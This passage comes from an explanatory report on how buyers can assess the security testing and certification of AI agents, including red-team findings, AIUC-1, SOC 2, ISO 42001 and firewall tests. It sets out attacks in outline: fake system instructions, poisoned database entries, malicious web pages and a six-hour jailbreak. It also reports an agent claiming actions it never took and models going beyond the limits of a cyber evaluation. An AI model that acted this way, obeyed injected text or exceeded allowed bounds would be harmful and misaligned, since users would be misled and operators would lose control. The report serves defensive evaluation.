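- **Logs.** An agent that files an invoice and one that files it and also forwards it to a stranger may both reply "done".
- **Standing instructions.** The vendor may have told the agent to trust any mail that appears to come from the customer's own domain. A tester who doesn't know this might never forge such an address.
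- **Source code.** The agent may have a tool that ordinary requests never trigger, or keep a memory that one customer's data could enter and another's request could retrieve.

A vendor can share all of this under a confidentiality agreement with much less risk than a model developer takes in sharing weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know what access the auditor had to interpret an audit properly. A customer doesn't need technical knowledge to ask the vendor what that access was.

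### A black-box test of a travel agent

Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Milliman, a consulting firm, built a fictional assistant that books holidays in Cornwall, and the Israeli security company DeepKeep attacked it. DeepKeep did not see the code and worked only through the agent's public endpoint, the address to which users send requests. An automated attacker ran attempts at scale, while researchers handled the harder multi-turn conversations by hand.

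The black-box testers reported nine findings. After a polite follow-up question, the agent revealed the database query and internal calls it had used, so the testers learned part of the design, which they hadn't been shown. A request for everything about every hotel in Cornwall triggered so many tool calls that an outside service reached its limit. The agent also confirmed a free night after receiving a fake system instruction combined with a story of personal hardship. Milliman concluded that the agent's protection, which relied on written instructions and a check of each request's topic, wasn't good enough for real use.

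Some findings also show the limits of testing from outside. The agent said it had added a column to the hotel database, and it disclosed a supposed third party's booking details. Language models sometimes report actions they haven't taken and invent details about people, so an outside tester can't tell from the replies alone whether the database changed or the customer existed. Someone with access to the database could quickly check both.

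In its own testing, Milliman found another weakness. A hotel owner adds a fake official notice to the hotel's database entry, claiming that its competitors have lost their licences. When a user later asks for a room, the agent repeats the notice as fact and recommends only that hotel. An in-house tester can plant such an entry directly, but a tester at the public endpoint would first have to find a way to write to the database.

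DeepKeep also sells a firewall for AI agents, and Milliman tested it after the attacks. It blocked 94% of hostile requests and wrongly stopped 4% of legitimate ones. Milliman doesn't report how many requests it tried or who wrote them. A company that sells both the test and the remedy benefits when the test finds many faults and when its product can stop the attacks used. The firewall checked only what users typed, so by Milliman's reasoning it would have missed the poisoned hotel entry.

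The agent was a demonstration that its makers call highly vulnerable, so its failures are weak evidence of how commercial agents would perform. The exercise does show that a few skilled outsiders with no inside knowledge can find many serious faults in a weakly protected agent. They may find far fewer in a well-protected one, and a short list of faults is harder to interpret.

### How much testing vendors disclose

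In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the makers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. From 95 candidates, they kept general-purpose agents that people could use without programming. Each agent also had to have a large audience or come from a developer that was either worth at least $1 billion or prominent in industry safety initiatives.

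Seven of the researchers used public material to fill in 45 fields for each agent, each covering the subjects they knew best. A colleague checked every entry, and the team resolved 37 discrepancies across the 1,350 fields. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections, but the team received substantive comments on only four agents.

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
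| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| A bug bounty or a programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| No compliance standard, such as SOC 2 | 5 |

The three agents with documented third-party testing were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Another four fell between "none" and "documented", probably including HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents. Breeze's documentation mentions a test by an outside company, PacketLabs, but gives no method or results. Even among the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had makers that disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index website.

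These figures count disclosures, and a vendor that publishes nothing may still test thoroughly. It may want to hide its weak points from attackers, its contract with the tester may forbid publication, or it may have had a bad result. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" where they found no public information and "none" only where they confirmed that there was nothing, and they acknowledge that they may have missed internal work. A buyer who finds nothing on a vendor's website should ask for the test report before drawing a conclusion.

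The sample also leaves out most of the market that concerns small organisations. The criteria favour large companies and exclude agents made for one field, so a small vendor's email agent for accountants would almost certainly not qualify. Small vendors may disclose even less because they have fewer staff to write such documents, but the Index can't confirm this. It does suggest that buyers are more likely to find a compliance standard, which 25 of the 30 agents had, than published internal safety results, which only five had.

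### What outsiders found, and what stopped them

One agent in the Index, Perplexity's web browser Comet, had very high autonomy and almost no published safety testing. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no evaluation of Comet itself and no third-party test. During 2025, outside security researchers found several ways to attack it. In one, the browser could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, and in another, a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected. One of the reports came from Brave, which makes a competing browser and so had a commercial reason to look for faults in Comet, though it needed no one's permission to publish them.

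Government testers have much more expertise than most private ones, but they too depend on access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government, often before release. In 2026 it examined the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, so the public had no independent evidence that the updates worked.

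AISI's access came into doubt in September, with reports that it would not be able to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House had reportedly asked the companies to withhold the models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the British AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But its access depends on voluntary agreements, and the minister warned against assuming that any such arrangement is permanent.

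AISI also had to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations because of its own safety failures. OpenAI reported 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a cyber evaluation that AISI began in July. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another company. AISI had given the agents live internet access to make conditions resemble a real attack. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. AISI also tests only the model inside a small vendor's product, and the vendor cannot control whether or when the tests happen.

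### Bug bounties and legal protection

A vendor can also invite outsiders to look for faults, either through a bug bounty that pays for each valid report or through an unpaid disclosure programme that accepts reports under published rules. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI vendors listed by the research firm Gartner. They found that 40% ran bounties, 16% had unpaid programmes and 36% offered no public way to report a fault. Most of the others gave little more than an email address.

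Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI faults specifically. Among the policies that named each kind of fault, vendors accepted reports as follows:

| Fault | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding some faults from their bounties. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. Meta excluded faults that a researcher couldn't reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded faults it couldn't fix directly. GitHub accepted some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. These reasons make sense for a programme that pays per fault, since anyone can make a chatbot say something false. But as a result,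 bounties cover the accounting firm's security worries fairly well and its reliability worries hardly at all. Most would probably not cover an agent that misreads an invoice and pays the wrong amount with no attacker involved.

Earlier studies that Piao and colleagues cite found that bounties increase the number of reports, often for less money than internal security work, but those studies concerned conventional software. A bounty also produces no attack success rate, because nobody records the failed attempts. If a small vendor receives no reports in a year, its agent may be very secure, or perhaps no skilled researcher thought it was worth testing.

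Researchers may hesitate to test a system if they fear a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. Some vendors therefore include a safe-harbour clause in their policies, promising legal protection to people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a different safe harbour, for developers, who could receive a lower penalty if they find a violation through regular audits, disclose it promptly and correct it.

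*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argued for legal protection for outside testers, standard reports and a way to pass each report to every company affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the systems let a researcher stay anonymous. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, yet most identified the model only by name, although developers also need to know its version and how the researcher accessed it. Organisations that receive reports don't share them by default, even when one flaw affects many systems. The email agent's vendor might therefore never hear of a flaw that someone reported to its model developer months earlier. Longpre and colleagues built an open-source form that can send one report to several developers and databases at once.

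### Automated red-teaming tools

Automated tools generate attacks, send them to the agent and score the responses, often with a language model at each stage. They suit a small vendor because one engineer can run them after every change. But most of the published evidence on what they catch comes from companies that make or sell them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker. The model's per-query success rate against indirect prompt injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so its failure rate fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so part of the improvement may reflect practice against that style of attack. For its jailbreak tests, the company addressed this by including attackers it had kept out of training. A vendor that repeatedly runs one tool and fixes whatever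 it finds creates the same problem on a smaller scale. The agent's score will improve even if it remains weak against attacks the tool never generates.

Human testers are still useful alongside automated tools. DeepKeep left the harder conversations to its researchers, and the human attackers in Nasr and colleagues' experiments outdid the automated search. An organisation can reasonably use these tools to run known attacks cheaply and often, so that human testers can spend their time on new ones.

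### Dividing the work

An outside tester can do most of the attacking for a vendor that has no red team, provided the vendor shares its logs and instructions. It can also confirm to customers that a repair worked, more credibly than the vendor's own staff can. In-house staff can do much of the routine checking that a vendor might otherwise pay outsiders for, such as rerunning old attacks on each build and removing tools that the agent doesn't need. A vendor with one engineer and a small budget would probably do best to have the engineer do this first, so that the vendor doesn't pay outsiders to find faults that a free kit would have found.

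Both the vendor's staff and its outside tester rely on the model developer to examine the model's weights, and neither sees how each customer sets up the agent. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as the joint product of the platform's provider and the customer, neither of whom can fully see what the other contributed.

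## AIUC-1, a certificate for individual agents

A small buyer can't collect what the vendor, the tester and the model developer each know about an agent, so it may look for a certificate instead. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for individual agents. AIUC issues a certificate for each agent that meets the standard. It also sells insurance for certified agents, which gives it a financial interest in the scheme.

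Schellman (2026), an American auditing firm that works with AIUC, says experts from Anthropic founded AIUC. It names the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE as partners in developing the standard. A consortium of security chiefs, which had over 60 members in February 2026, also took part. Sensiba, an accounting firm that joined the scheme as an auditor that summer, counted more than 250 members. Both firms say the members come from Fortune 500 companies, so the standard probably reflects the concerns of large buyers better than those of a 12-person accounting firm.

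### What the standard requires

The wording of the July 2026 release is in AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release has 53 numbered requirements, but AIUC had already merged two of them into others earlier in the year, which leaves 51 in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements in force | One example, applied to the email agent |
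|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data out of another customer's answers |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authorised privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Block requests outside the agent's purpose, such as medical questions |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict tool calls that would take unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who must approve a change of model |
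| Society | 2 | Have guardrails against using the agent for cyber-attacks |

AIUC lists its rules on tool calls under the reliability domain, so a buyer who reads only the security requirements would miss the rules that most directly concern a fraudulent payment.

Most of the 51 requirements are for a policy, a safeguard or a record. Six require testing by outsiders, covering hostile attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, risks the customer defines, false statements and tool calls. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains. He is right about society, where both requirements are to "implement or document" guardrails, but only partly right about safety, where three of the 12 requirements call for outside tests at least every three months.

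Some controls in the standard are optional. Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor "should" have and others that it "may" have, and its public registry marks the evidence for them as mandatory or supplemental. Under the rule on unsafe tool calls, the vendor "should" check each call before the agent makes it, cap the size and frequency of transactions, and log what happens, but human approval for sensitive actions is listed only as a "may". The email agent could therefore earn a certificate while paying invoices that nobody approves. A $5,000 cap, for example, would not stop a fake invoice for $4,800.

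AIUC also treats at least five whole requirements as optional. One covers ways for a user to pause or stop the agent, and another covers alerts that send high-risk outputs to a person. A third covers documents about the system, which can include a statement of what the vendor and the deployer are each responsible for. The accounting firm could use all three, but would have to ask whether its vendor had chosen them.

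### Adversarial testing, from wording to evidence

Requirement B001 shows how AIUC gets from a general aim to something an auditor can check. Its title is "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness". The text asks the vendor to run a testing programme that shows whether the agent withstands hostile inputs and prompt injection, organised by a classification of threats. The controls then describe what the vendor should do:

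- draw up a classification of attacks that fits the agent's design and use;
- test at least quarterly, for example with red-teaming, prompt injections, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls;
- record the test cases, methods and results, and restrict who can see them;
- assign each weakness an owner and a deadline according to its severity, and track the repair.

For the email agent, an auditor might expect to find "hidden text in a supplier's invoice" in the classification, a dated record of the attacks that used it, and an entry in the vendor's issue tracker for any attack that worked. AIUC labels the evidence for this requirement B001.1, adversarial testing.

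A vendor could satisfy much of this wording with a weak test. Neither B001 nor the other five testing requirements set a number of attempts or a maximum attack success rate. B001 doesn't call for adaptive attacks either, although a red team may use them. The vendor should give weaknesses deadlines for fixing them, so the wording seems to allow a known weakness to stay open when AIUC issues the certificate. AIUC recommends that a bank's own assurance records list "open findings and conditions", and the accounting firm would want the same list from its vendor.

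B001 mentions an outside tester only in its title, whereas under the main text of the requirement on tool calls, the vendor must appoint expert third parties and keep records of their qualifications and independence. Read literally, B001 might accept a quarterly test by the vendor's own staff. AIUC evidently doesn't read it that way, since it lists B001.1 as an item of "external evaluation of the deployed system".

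The quarterly revisions can miss outdated references. B001 still cites the 2023 edition of a NIST document on attacks against machine learning as its example of a classification, although AIUC cites the 2025 edition in the sources of the same submission. This does little harm because the document is only an example, but it suggests that a recent revision date doesn't guarantee that the attacks covered are up to date.

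### From scoping to renewal

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes most of the process, and Sensiba and AIUC add details. In order, the steps are:

1. **Scoping.** The vendor defines which agent it wants certified, and the auditor reviews how it works. Schellman says that a vendor with several agents typically starts with the riskiest.
2. **Gap assessment.** AIUC's staff collect the vendor's policies, technical documents and test procedures, and identify what is missing.
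3. **Repair.** AIUC helps the vendor to fill the gaps, which may mean writing a policy, changing a working practice or building a safeguard.
4. **Technical tests.** AIUC attacks the agent and checks for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, false statements and harmful outputs.
5. **Evidence audit.** An auditing firm that AIUC has accredited examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.
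6. **Certificate.** AIUC reviews the material from the assessment and issues the certificate.
7. **Quarterly tests.** AIUC tests the agent again at least every three months.
8. **Annual renewal.** The auditor repeats the review after a year.

The auditing firms describe the division of work somewhat differently. Schellman says that AIUC finds the vendor's gaps and helps to close them, while Schellman itself only assesses and never consults. Sensiba says that vendors work with the auditor throughout, both to gather evidence and to identify gaps. In both accounts, someone who helps the vendor prepare also helps decide the result.

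Sensiba (2026) says that the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. With those records, the auditor could answer questions that a black-box tester cannot. But AIUC runs the attacks and a different firm reads the logs, so the extra access improves the test only if the two share their findings.

Schellman says that most organisations take around four to eight weeks. For up to 51 requirements, that means meeting as many as one to three each working day, in addition to undergoing the attacks and the audit. Few vendors could write their policies and build their safeguards from scratch that quickly, so the estimate probably applies to companies that already have most of what they need. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to auditors, already had an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report when its agents received their AIUC-1 certificate. The repair step will probably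 take longer for a small vendor with neither.

Schellman's guide gives no price. A small vendor asking for a quotation needs figures for both AIUC's tests and the auditor's work, covering the first year, the quarterly tests and the renewal. It also needs to count its own staff's time. If a vendor with three engineers had one of them spend half of each week on certification for eight weeks, it would lose four weeks of that engineer's other work, which would affect it more than it would a large vendor.

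### What passing the tests means

Sensiba says the technical tests include "thousands of adversarial prompts". According to the wiki page *AIUC-1* on ai-era.pages.dev, the automation company UiPath said the tests for its own certificate included "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios".

If AIUC divided 2,000 scenarios equally among the six testing requirements, each would get about 333. Even if an agent passed every scenario for a requirement, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.9% on its failure rate for that requirement.

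The pass mark matters more than the number of scans. According to the show notes for Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't." This could mean that one successful attack fails the agent, or that AIUC tolerates some successful attacks. With a tolerance of 1%, an agent could pass even if 20 out of 2,000 attacks succeeded.

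A rule that agents must withstand every attack seems unlikely if the attacks are good. In the late-2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks on the strongest model succeeded 0.5% of the time. An agent with that rate would fail about ten of 2,000 independent attempts, and would have about a one in 20,000 chance of withstanding them all. So if certified agents do withstand every attack, either their filters add a great deal of protection or the attacks are easier than those in the competition.

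The attacks may be easier to resist. Schellman writes that the scenarios come from real-world incidents, so at least their starting points are attacks that someone has already used. In CAISI's hijacking tests, known attacks succeeded far less often than new ones written for the agent. AIUC may also write new attacks for each agent, and a vendor that has been through the process would know.

A reader who doesn't know how many applicants fail can't tell how well the certificate separates strong agents from weak ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the agents that apply are weak and that all the strong ones pass. If nine in ten weak agents fail, 91% of the certified agents are strong. If only two in ten fail, the share is 56%, only slightly above the 50% among all applicants. Even the failure rate would be hard to interpret, because AIUC helps vendors repair their agents before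 it tests them, so a low rate might mean that the tests are easy or that the repairs work.

Withdrawn certificates would be informative for the same reason. Quarterly tests protect the accounting firm only if a bad result has consequences, such as a suspension that customers hear about. If AIUC gave a vendor six months to fix a serious weakness and told nobody, the firm would keep using the payment tool in the meantime. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

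### Auditors, revisions and certified companies

Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026. BSI, the British standards body, also offers the certification, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer and full accreditation in November, after a "witness audit" in which AIUC watched it assess a client, the customer-service company Cresta.

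A witness audit is better evidence of competence than an application form because the accrediting body sees how the auditor assesses a real agent. In this scheme, though, AIUC writes the standard, evaluates the auditor and relies on that auditor's work when it issues the certificate. If AIUC misunderstood a risk, a witness audit would confirm only that the auditor understood it in the same way.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, which is fast for a certification standard, so two vendors with the same badge may have met different versions. The July 2026 release includes detailed rules for agents that write code. Such an agent should by default produce the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, check that the software packages it recommends exist, and keep passwords out of its code. These rules matter little for an email agent, but they could matter a good deal to a small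 vendor that sells a coding assistant.

Early certificates have gone mostly to technology companies that sell to other businesses. Besides UiPath and Fieldguide, the holders include ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Fin, which makes a customer-service agent. The wiki page also lists ElevenLabs as a technical contributor to the standard, so at least one company seems to have helped with the rules under which AIUC certified it. Fieldguide also has two roles, since AIUC certified its agents and its platform supports auditors who carry out AIUC-1 audits.

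Companies can add the certificate to their entries in the STAR registry, where the Cloud Security Alliance lists companies' security assurances. Buyers can then check that a certificate exists without relying on the vendor's website. However, the alliance helped develop AIUC-1, and an entry in its registry is not a further test of the agent.

In October 2026 AIUC gained a much better-known partner, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for accountants that governs SOC 2. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the two organisations were offering a new certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 reviews.

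Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because an attacker could reach the accounting firm's data through either the vendor's systems or the agent. SOC 2 covers the vendor's general controls, such as who can log in to its servers, while AIUC-1 covers the agent. But the two reviews address both risks only if they concern the same product. A vendor might have a SOC 2 report on its main hosting platform and an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that runs partly somewhere else.

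"Comprehensive" is also a stronger claim than AIUC itself made three months earlier, when it told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a customer has configured and controlled a particular use properly. If the accounting firm lets its agent pay any supplier any amount, neither half of the combined review would correct that.

Zeltser had pointed out that AIUC-1's status as a "standard" rested on AIUC's own authority. The AICPA could change this and give buyers an outside check if it sets rules for the AIUC-1 part and disciplines auditors who break them. Buyers gain less if it only lends its name and the familiar SOC 2 report. American accountants may be especially inclined to trust the combined product because they already know SOC 2, but that knowledge doesn't help them judge a prompt injection test.

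### Who decides what counts as the agent

Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor can make similar choices about tools, data flows and the setting the agent works in.

The vendor of the email agent could present its product as two agents, one that sorts and answers mail and another that pays invoices, and have only the first certified. The certificate would be accurate, but the vendor's website might show the badge next to the name of the whole product, and the accounting firm would probably assume that it covered payments. Certifying only the mail agent may also be easier, because AIUC decides which requirements apply based on the agent's capabilities, architecture and setting, and an agent that can't pay anyone needs fewer safeguards on its tools.

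AIUC offered a partial answer in its July submission, without mentioning Zeltser. It proposed defining an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. Its broader term, "agentic system", covers everything through which one or more agents operate, including their tools, permissions, memory, human oversight and surroundings. AIUC advised banks to assess the complete system, arguing that testing the underlying model alone can't show whether a particular deployment is under control.

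These definitions would help if AIUC applied them to its own certificates and required vendors to include every tool they sell with the agent. The two halves of the email product would then count as one agentic system. But AIUC wrote the definitions for a regulator's glossary and its advice for banks reviewing their own use of AI. It describes its own scheme more loosely, saying that AIUC-1 applies to "identified agentic systems", so someone still has to identify those systems.

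Vendors need some freedom to choose what to certify, because a product that connects to 40 other services allows too many combinations for anyone to test. They may also have good reasons to certify the most common set-up first. The objection is strongest when the omitted part is the dangerous one and the buyer can't tell it is missing. Zeltser advises buyers to distrust a certificate whose scope is only "the agent", because it usually won't cover what they use.

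### Whether certified agents have fewer breaches

AIUC has described what its certificate means in different ways. When Fieldguide announced its certificate in May 2026, Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy for enterprises". In the July submission, to which Dattani contributed, AIUC wrote that certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety. The July wording is more accurate, because an agent can meet every requirement and still be deceived by a fake invoice that no tester anticipated.

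The announcements by Schellman, Fieldguide and Sensiba describe how AIUC-1 works but give no figures on incidents, so they can't show whether conforming to it reduces breaches. A useful study would follow certified agents and similar uncertified ones for a year or more and compare how often attackers caused real harm.

Such a study would be hard to do well. Companies that already hold other security certificates may suffer fewer breaches whether or not they add AIUC-1, so a simple comparison would overstate the scheme's benefit. Certified vendors also have to keep logs and may notice incidents that others miss, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

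Serious breaches may also be rare. Suppose that 5% of uncertified agents have one each year and that certification halves the rate (both figures are invented). Researchers would need about 900 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AIUC-1's first outside auditor began work in February 2026, so the scheme may take years to certify that many agents.

The researchers would also have to agree on what to count. AIUC has proposed a common classification of incidents by the source of the failure, its consequences, how long it took to detect and which control limited the loss. It would include near misses, such as a payment to a fraudster that the bank happened to stop. If vendors all used this classification and reported honestly, an outsider could eventually compare their records.

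A flaw reported in a certified product does not necessarily show that AIUC tested it badly. The flaw may be in a tool outside the certificate's scope, or depend on a technique that nobody knew at the time of the last test. It would be much stronger evidence of bad testing if an ordinary hidden instruction could exploit a flaw in a tool that AIUC had tested a month earlier.

It would also raise doubts about other certificates, because AIUC runs the technical tests for all of them. The company warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", and its own scheme is exposed to that risk. If AIUC's scenarios omit some kind of fake invoice, every certified email agent may have the same untested weakness, and switching to another certified vendor would not protect a customer from it.

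## Other kinds of certificate and independent test

Most of the certificates and test reports a vendor can show customers cover either the company that made the agent or a separate product that filters the agent's traffic, rather than the agent itself. The vendor of the email agent may well have two or three of these and no AIUC-1 certificate, so the accounting firm needs to know what each examiner looked at.

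### ISO/IEC 42001: how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control the risks of the AI it builds or uses. The organisation must assess those risks and the AI's effects on people, decide how to treat the risks, audit itself and have its management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation records in a "statement of applicability" which ones it has adopted and why it left out the others.

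The certifier first reads the documents and checks that the organisation is ready for a full audit. Its auditors then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The organisation has to close any serious gaps they find before it gets the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

Suppose the email agent's vendor lists prompt injection in its risk register, names a responsible engineer and promises a test every quarter. The auditor would ask for the record of the last test and evidence that management saw it, but would not attack the agent. If 6 of 300 hostile emails had worked and management had accepted that risk in writing, the vendor could still conform, because the standard sets no maximum attack success rate. A vendor that had never tested anything would find it harder to conform, because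 the controls include verifying and validating AI systems. The certificate is therefore fair evidence that someone at the vendor is responsible for the problem and that bad news reaches management, but it gives very little information about how often a fake invoice would fool the agent.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements, including what auditors must know about AI, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers had issued ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before this standard existed, so a buyer looking at an early certificate could ask whether the certifier has since been accredited under ISO/IEC 42006.

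### SOC 2: controls at a service company

SOC 2 reports cover vendors that handle other companies' data. The vendor describes its system and asserts that its controls meet the criteria of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). An outside auditor tests the controls and signs an opinion. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year.

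One control might be that the vendor removes departing employees' access within a day. The auditor would pick a sample of people who left and compare their departure dates with the access records. A Type 2 report lists each test and any exceptions, so a reader of the full report learns much more than they would from a certificate, provided the auditor did the work properly.

None of the SOC 2 criteria is specific to AI. They require a vendor to identify and manage its risks in general, and a thorough auditor might take that to include prompt injection. But a vendor can get a clean opinion without anyone sending its agent a hostile email. The combined product that the AICPA and AIUC announced in October 2026 does not make an ordinary SOC 2 report more informative about agents.

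Two parts of a SOC 2 report are especially useful to a small buyer. One lists the controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, such as deciding who may log in. If the buyer ignores that list, the auditor's opinion may not hold for the buyer's account. The other explains how the report treats the vendor's own suppliers. A vendor may leave a supplier's controls out of the examination (the "carve-out" method), and for an agent that supplier could be the model developer.

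Some control frameworks do cover AI. The AI Controls Matrix has 18 domains, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) explains how companies that build applications on other developers' models should implement it. The guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. The assessment method should include adversarial testing "where applicable", so a company could argue that it doesn't apply. Assessors must be independent of the teams that develop and run the system, but they need not be a third party.

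### Tests of AI firewalls

An AI firewall inspects the text going into and out of a language model and blocks suspected attacks and leaks. A small vendor may buy one because it can't build good filters itself. Its customers then depend on a product they have probably never heard of, and most of the evidence about these products comes from their makers.

In March 2026, SecureIQLab, a testing laboratory in Texas, announced a test of up to 20 vendors in 32 scenarios and described its test plan as the first independent one for such products (SecureIQLab, 2026). SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) names 18 candidates, including large companies such as Google and Cloudflare, and DeepKeep, which attacked Milliman's travel agent.

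The laboratory builds applications that use a language model and fills them with invented documents and personal data. In this data it plants "canary values", unique strings that prove a leak if they appear in an answer. Each firewall gets its own copy of the environment and runs with its maker's recommended settings, without special tuning. Testers attack with automated scripts and by hand, repeating each test case. Of the 32 scenarios, 24 are attacks and eight check whether the firewall blocks harmless text, such as an email that quotes a malicious prompt to warn about it.

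Each attack earns a score that depends on whether the firewall stopped it and whether it made a useful record:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocked and logged | 100% |
| Blocked, not logged | 75% |
| Logged, not blocked | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

This scale suits a company with security staff who read alerts. A hypothetical firewall that blocks every attack but logs none would score 75%. Another that logs every attack but blocks only 70% would score 77.5%, because it gets full marks for the attacks it blocks and a quarter of the marks for the rest. The accounting firm has nobody to read the logs, so it would be much safer with the first firewall, despite its lower score. SecureIQLab also weights its results by risk and business relevance, which could change the totals, but a small buyer should still look for the share of attacks blocked.

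The test plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP, a common way of connecting models to tools. One scenario covers "excessive agency", in which a manipulated model triggers an unsafe action through a plug-in, but SecureIQLab says it is not evaluating full agent systems. A product could therefore score well for blocking data theft and rude answers, yet buyers would have little evidence of whether it can stop a fraudulent payment.

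SecureIQLab funds the test itself and gives vendors two weeks to dispute their results. It also sells them the right to use the results in marketing. It planned to begin testing in earnest on 18 May 2026 and publish on 20 July. AMTSO, an association that sets rules for security testing, gives the same July date in its register entry, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), but it had entered that date by early June, while tests were still under way. The comparative report does not appear to have been published. A vendor that relies on one of the 18 products can ask the product's maker for the individual results.

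In August, SecureIQLab published results from a different test, of 12 cloud services that protect web applications. It sent each service 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests. A small part of the test concerned language models. Nine of the 12 services scored 100% for stopping prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%.

The nine perfect scores probably mean that SecureIQLab's injections were fairly easy to stop, since the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues usually got past each of the filters they tested. SecureIQLab's test can pick out a bad product but can't rank the nine that got full marks. It also included only 35 harmless requests meant for a language model, so a service that wrongly blocked none of them could still have a true false alarm rate of about 8%. On ordinary web traffic, four services raised no false alarms, while the worst wrongly blocked 275 of 1,452 requests.

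A score may also depend on which products the laboratory switched on. F5, a network security company, promotes its results in TechTarget's *SecureIQ report for F5 WAAP and AI Guardrails solution* (2026), where its protection for language models rose from 19% to 97% once the test included a second F5 product, AI Guardrails. A vendor that bought only the first product could truthfully say it uses an independently tested F5 service.

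Other laboratories are entering the field. In March 2026, NSS Labs announced a programme for testing AI protection systems. In September, a Chinese standards institute released the first results of a test of AI firewalls, according to 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026). The article reads like publicity for Huawei, whose firewall passed, and gives no scores. It mostly praises the product for using AI to detect hostile network traffic, including attacks that criminals wrote with AI. Protecting an agent against injected instructions is a different job, so two "AI firewalls" that have both passed a test may have little in common.

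### An assessment of an agent gateway

An agent gateway sits between an agent and the systems it uses, and checks each action before it happens. The British company FIOR sells one that gives every agent a cryptographic identity and can limit what it does, such as how often it acts. In principle, such a product could protect the accounting firm even after an injection has altered the agent's behaviour, because the gateway can check the agent's actions without interpreting the email.

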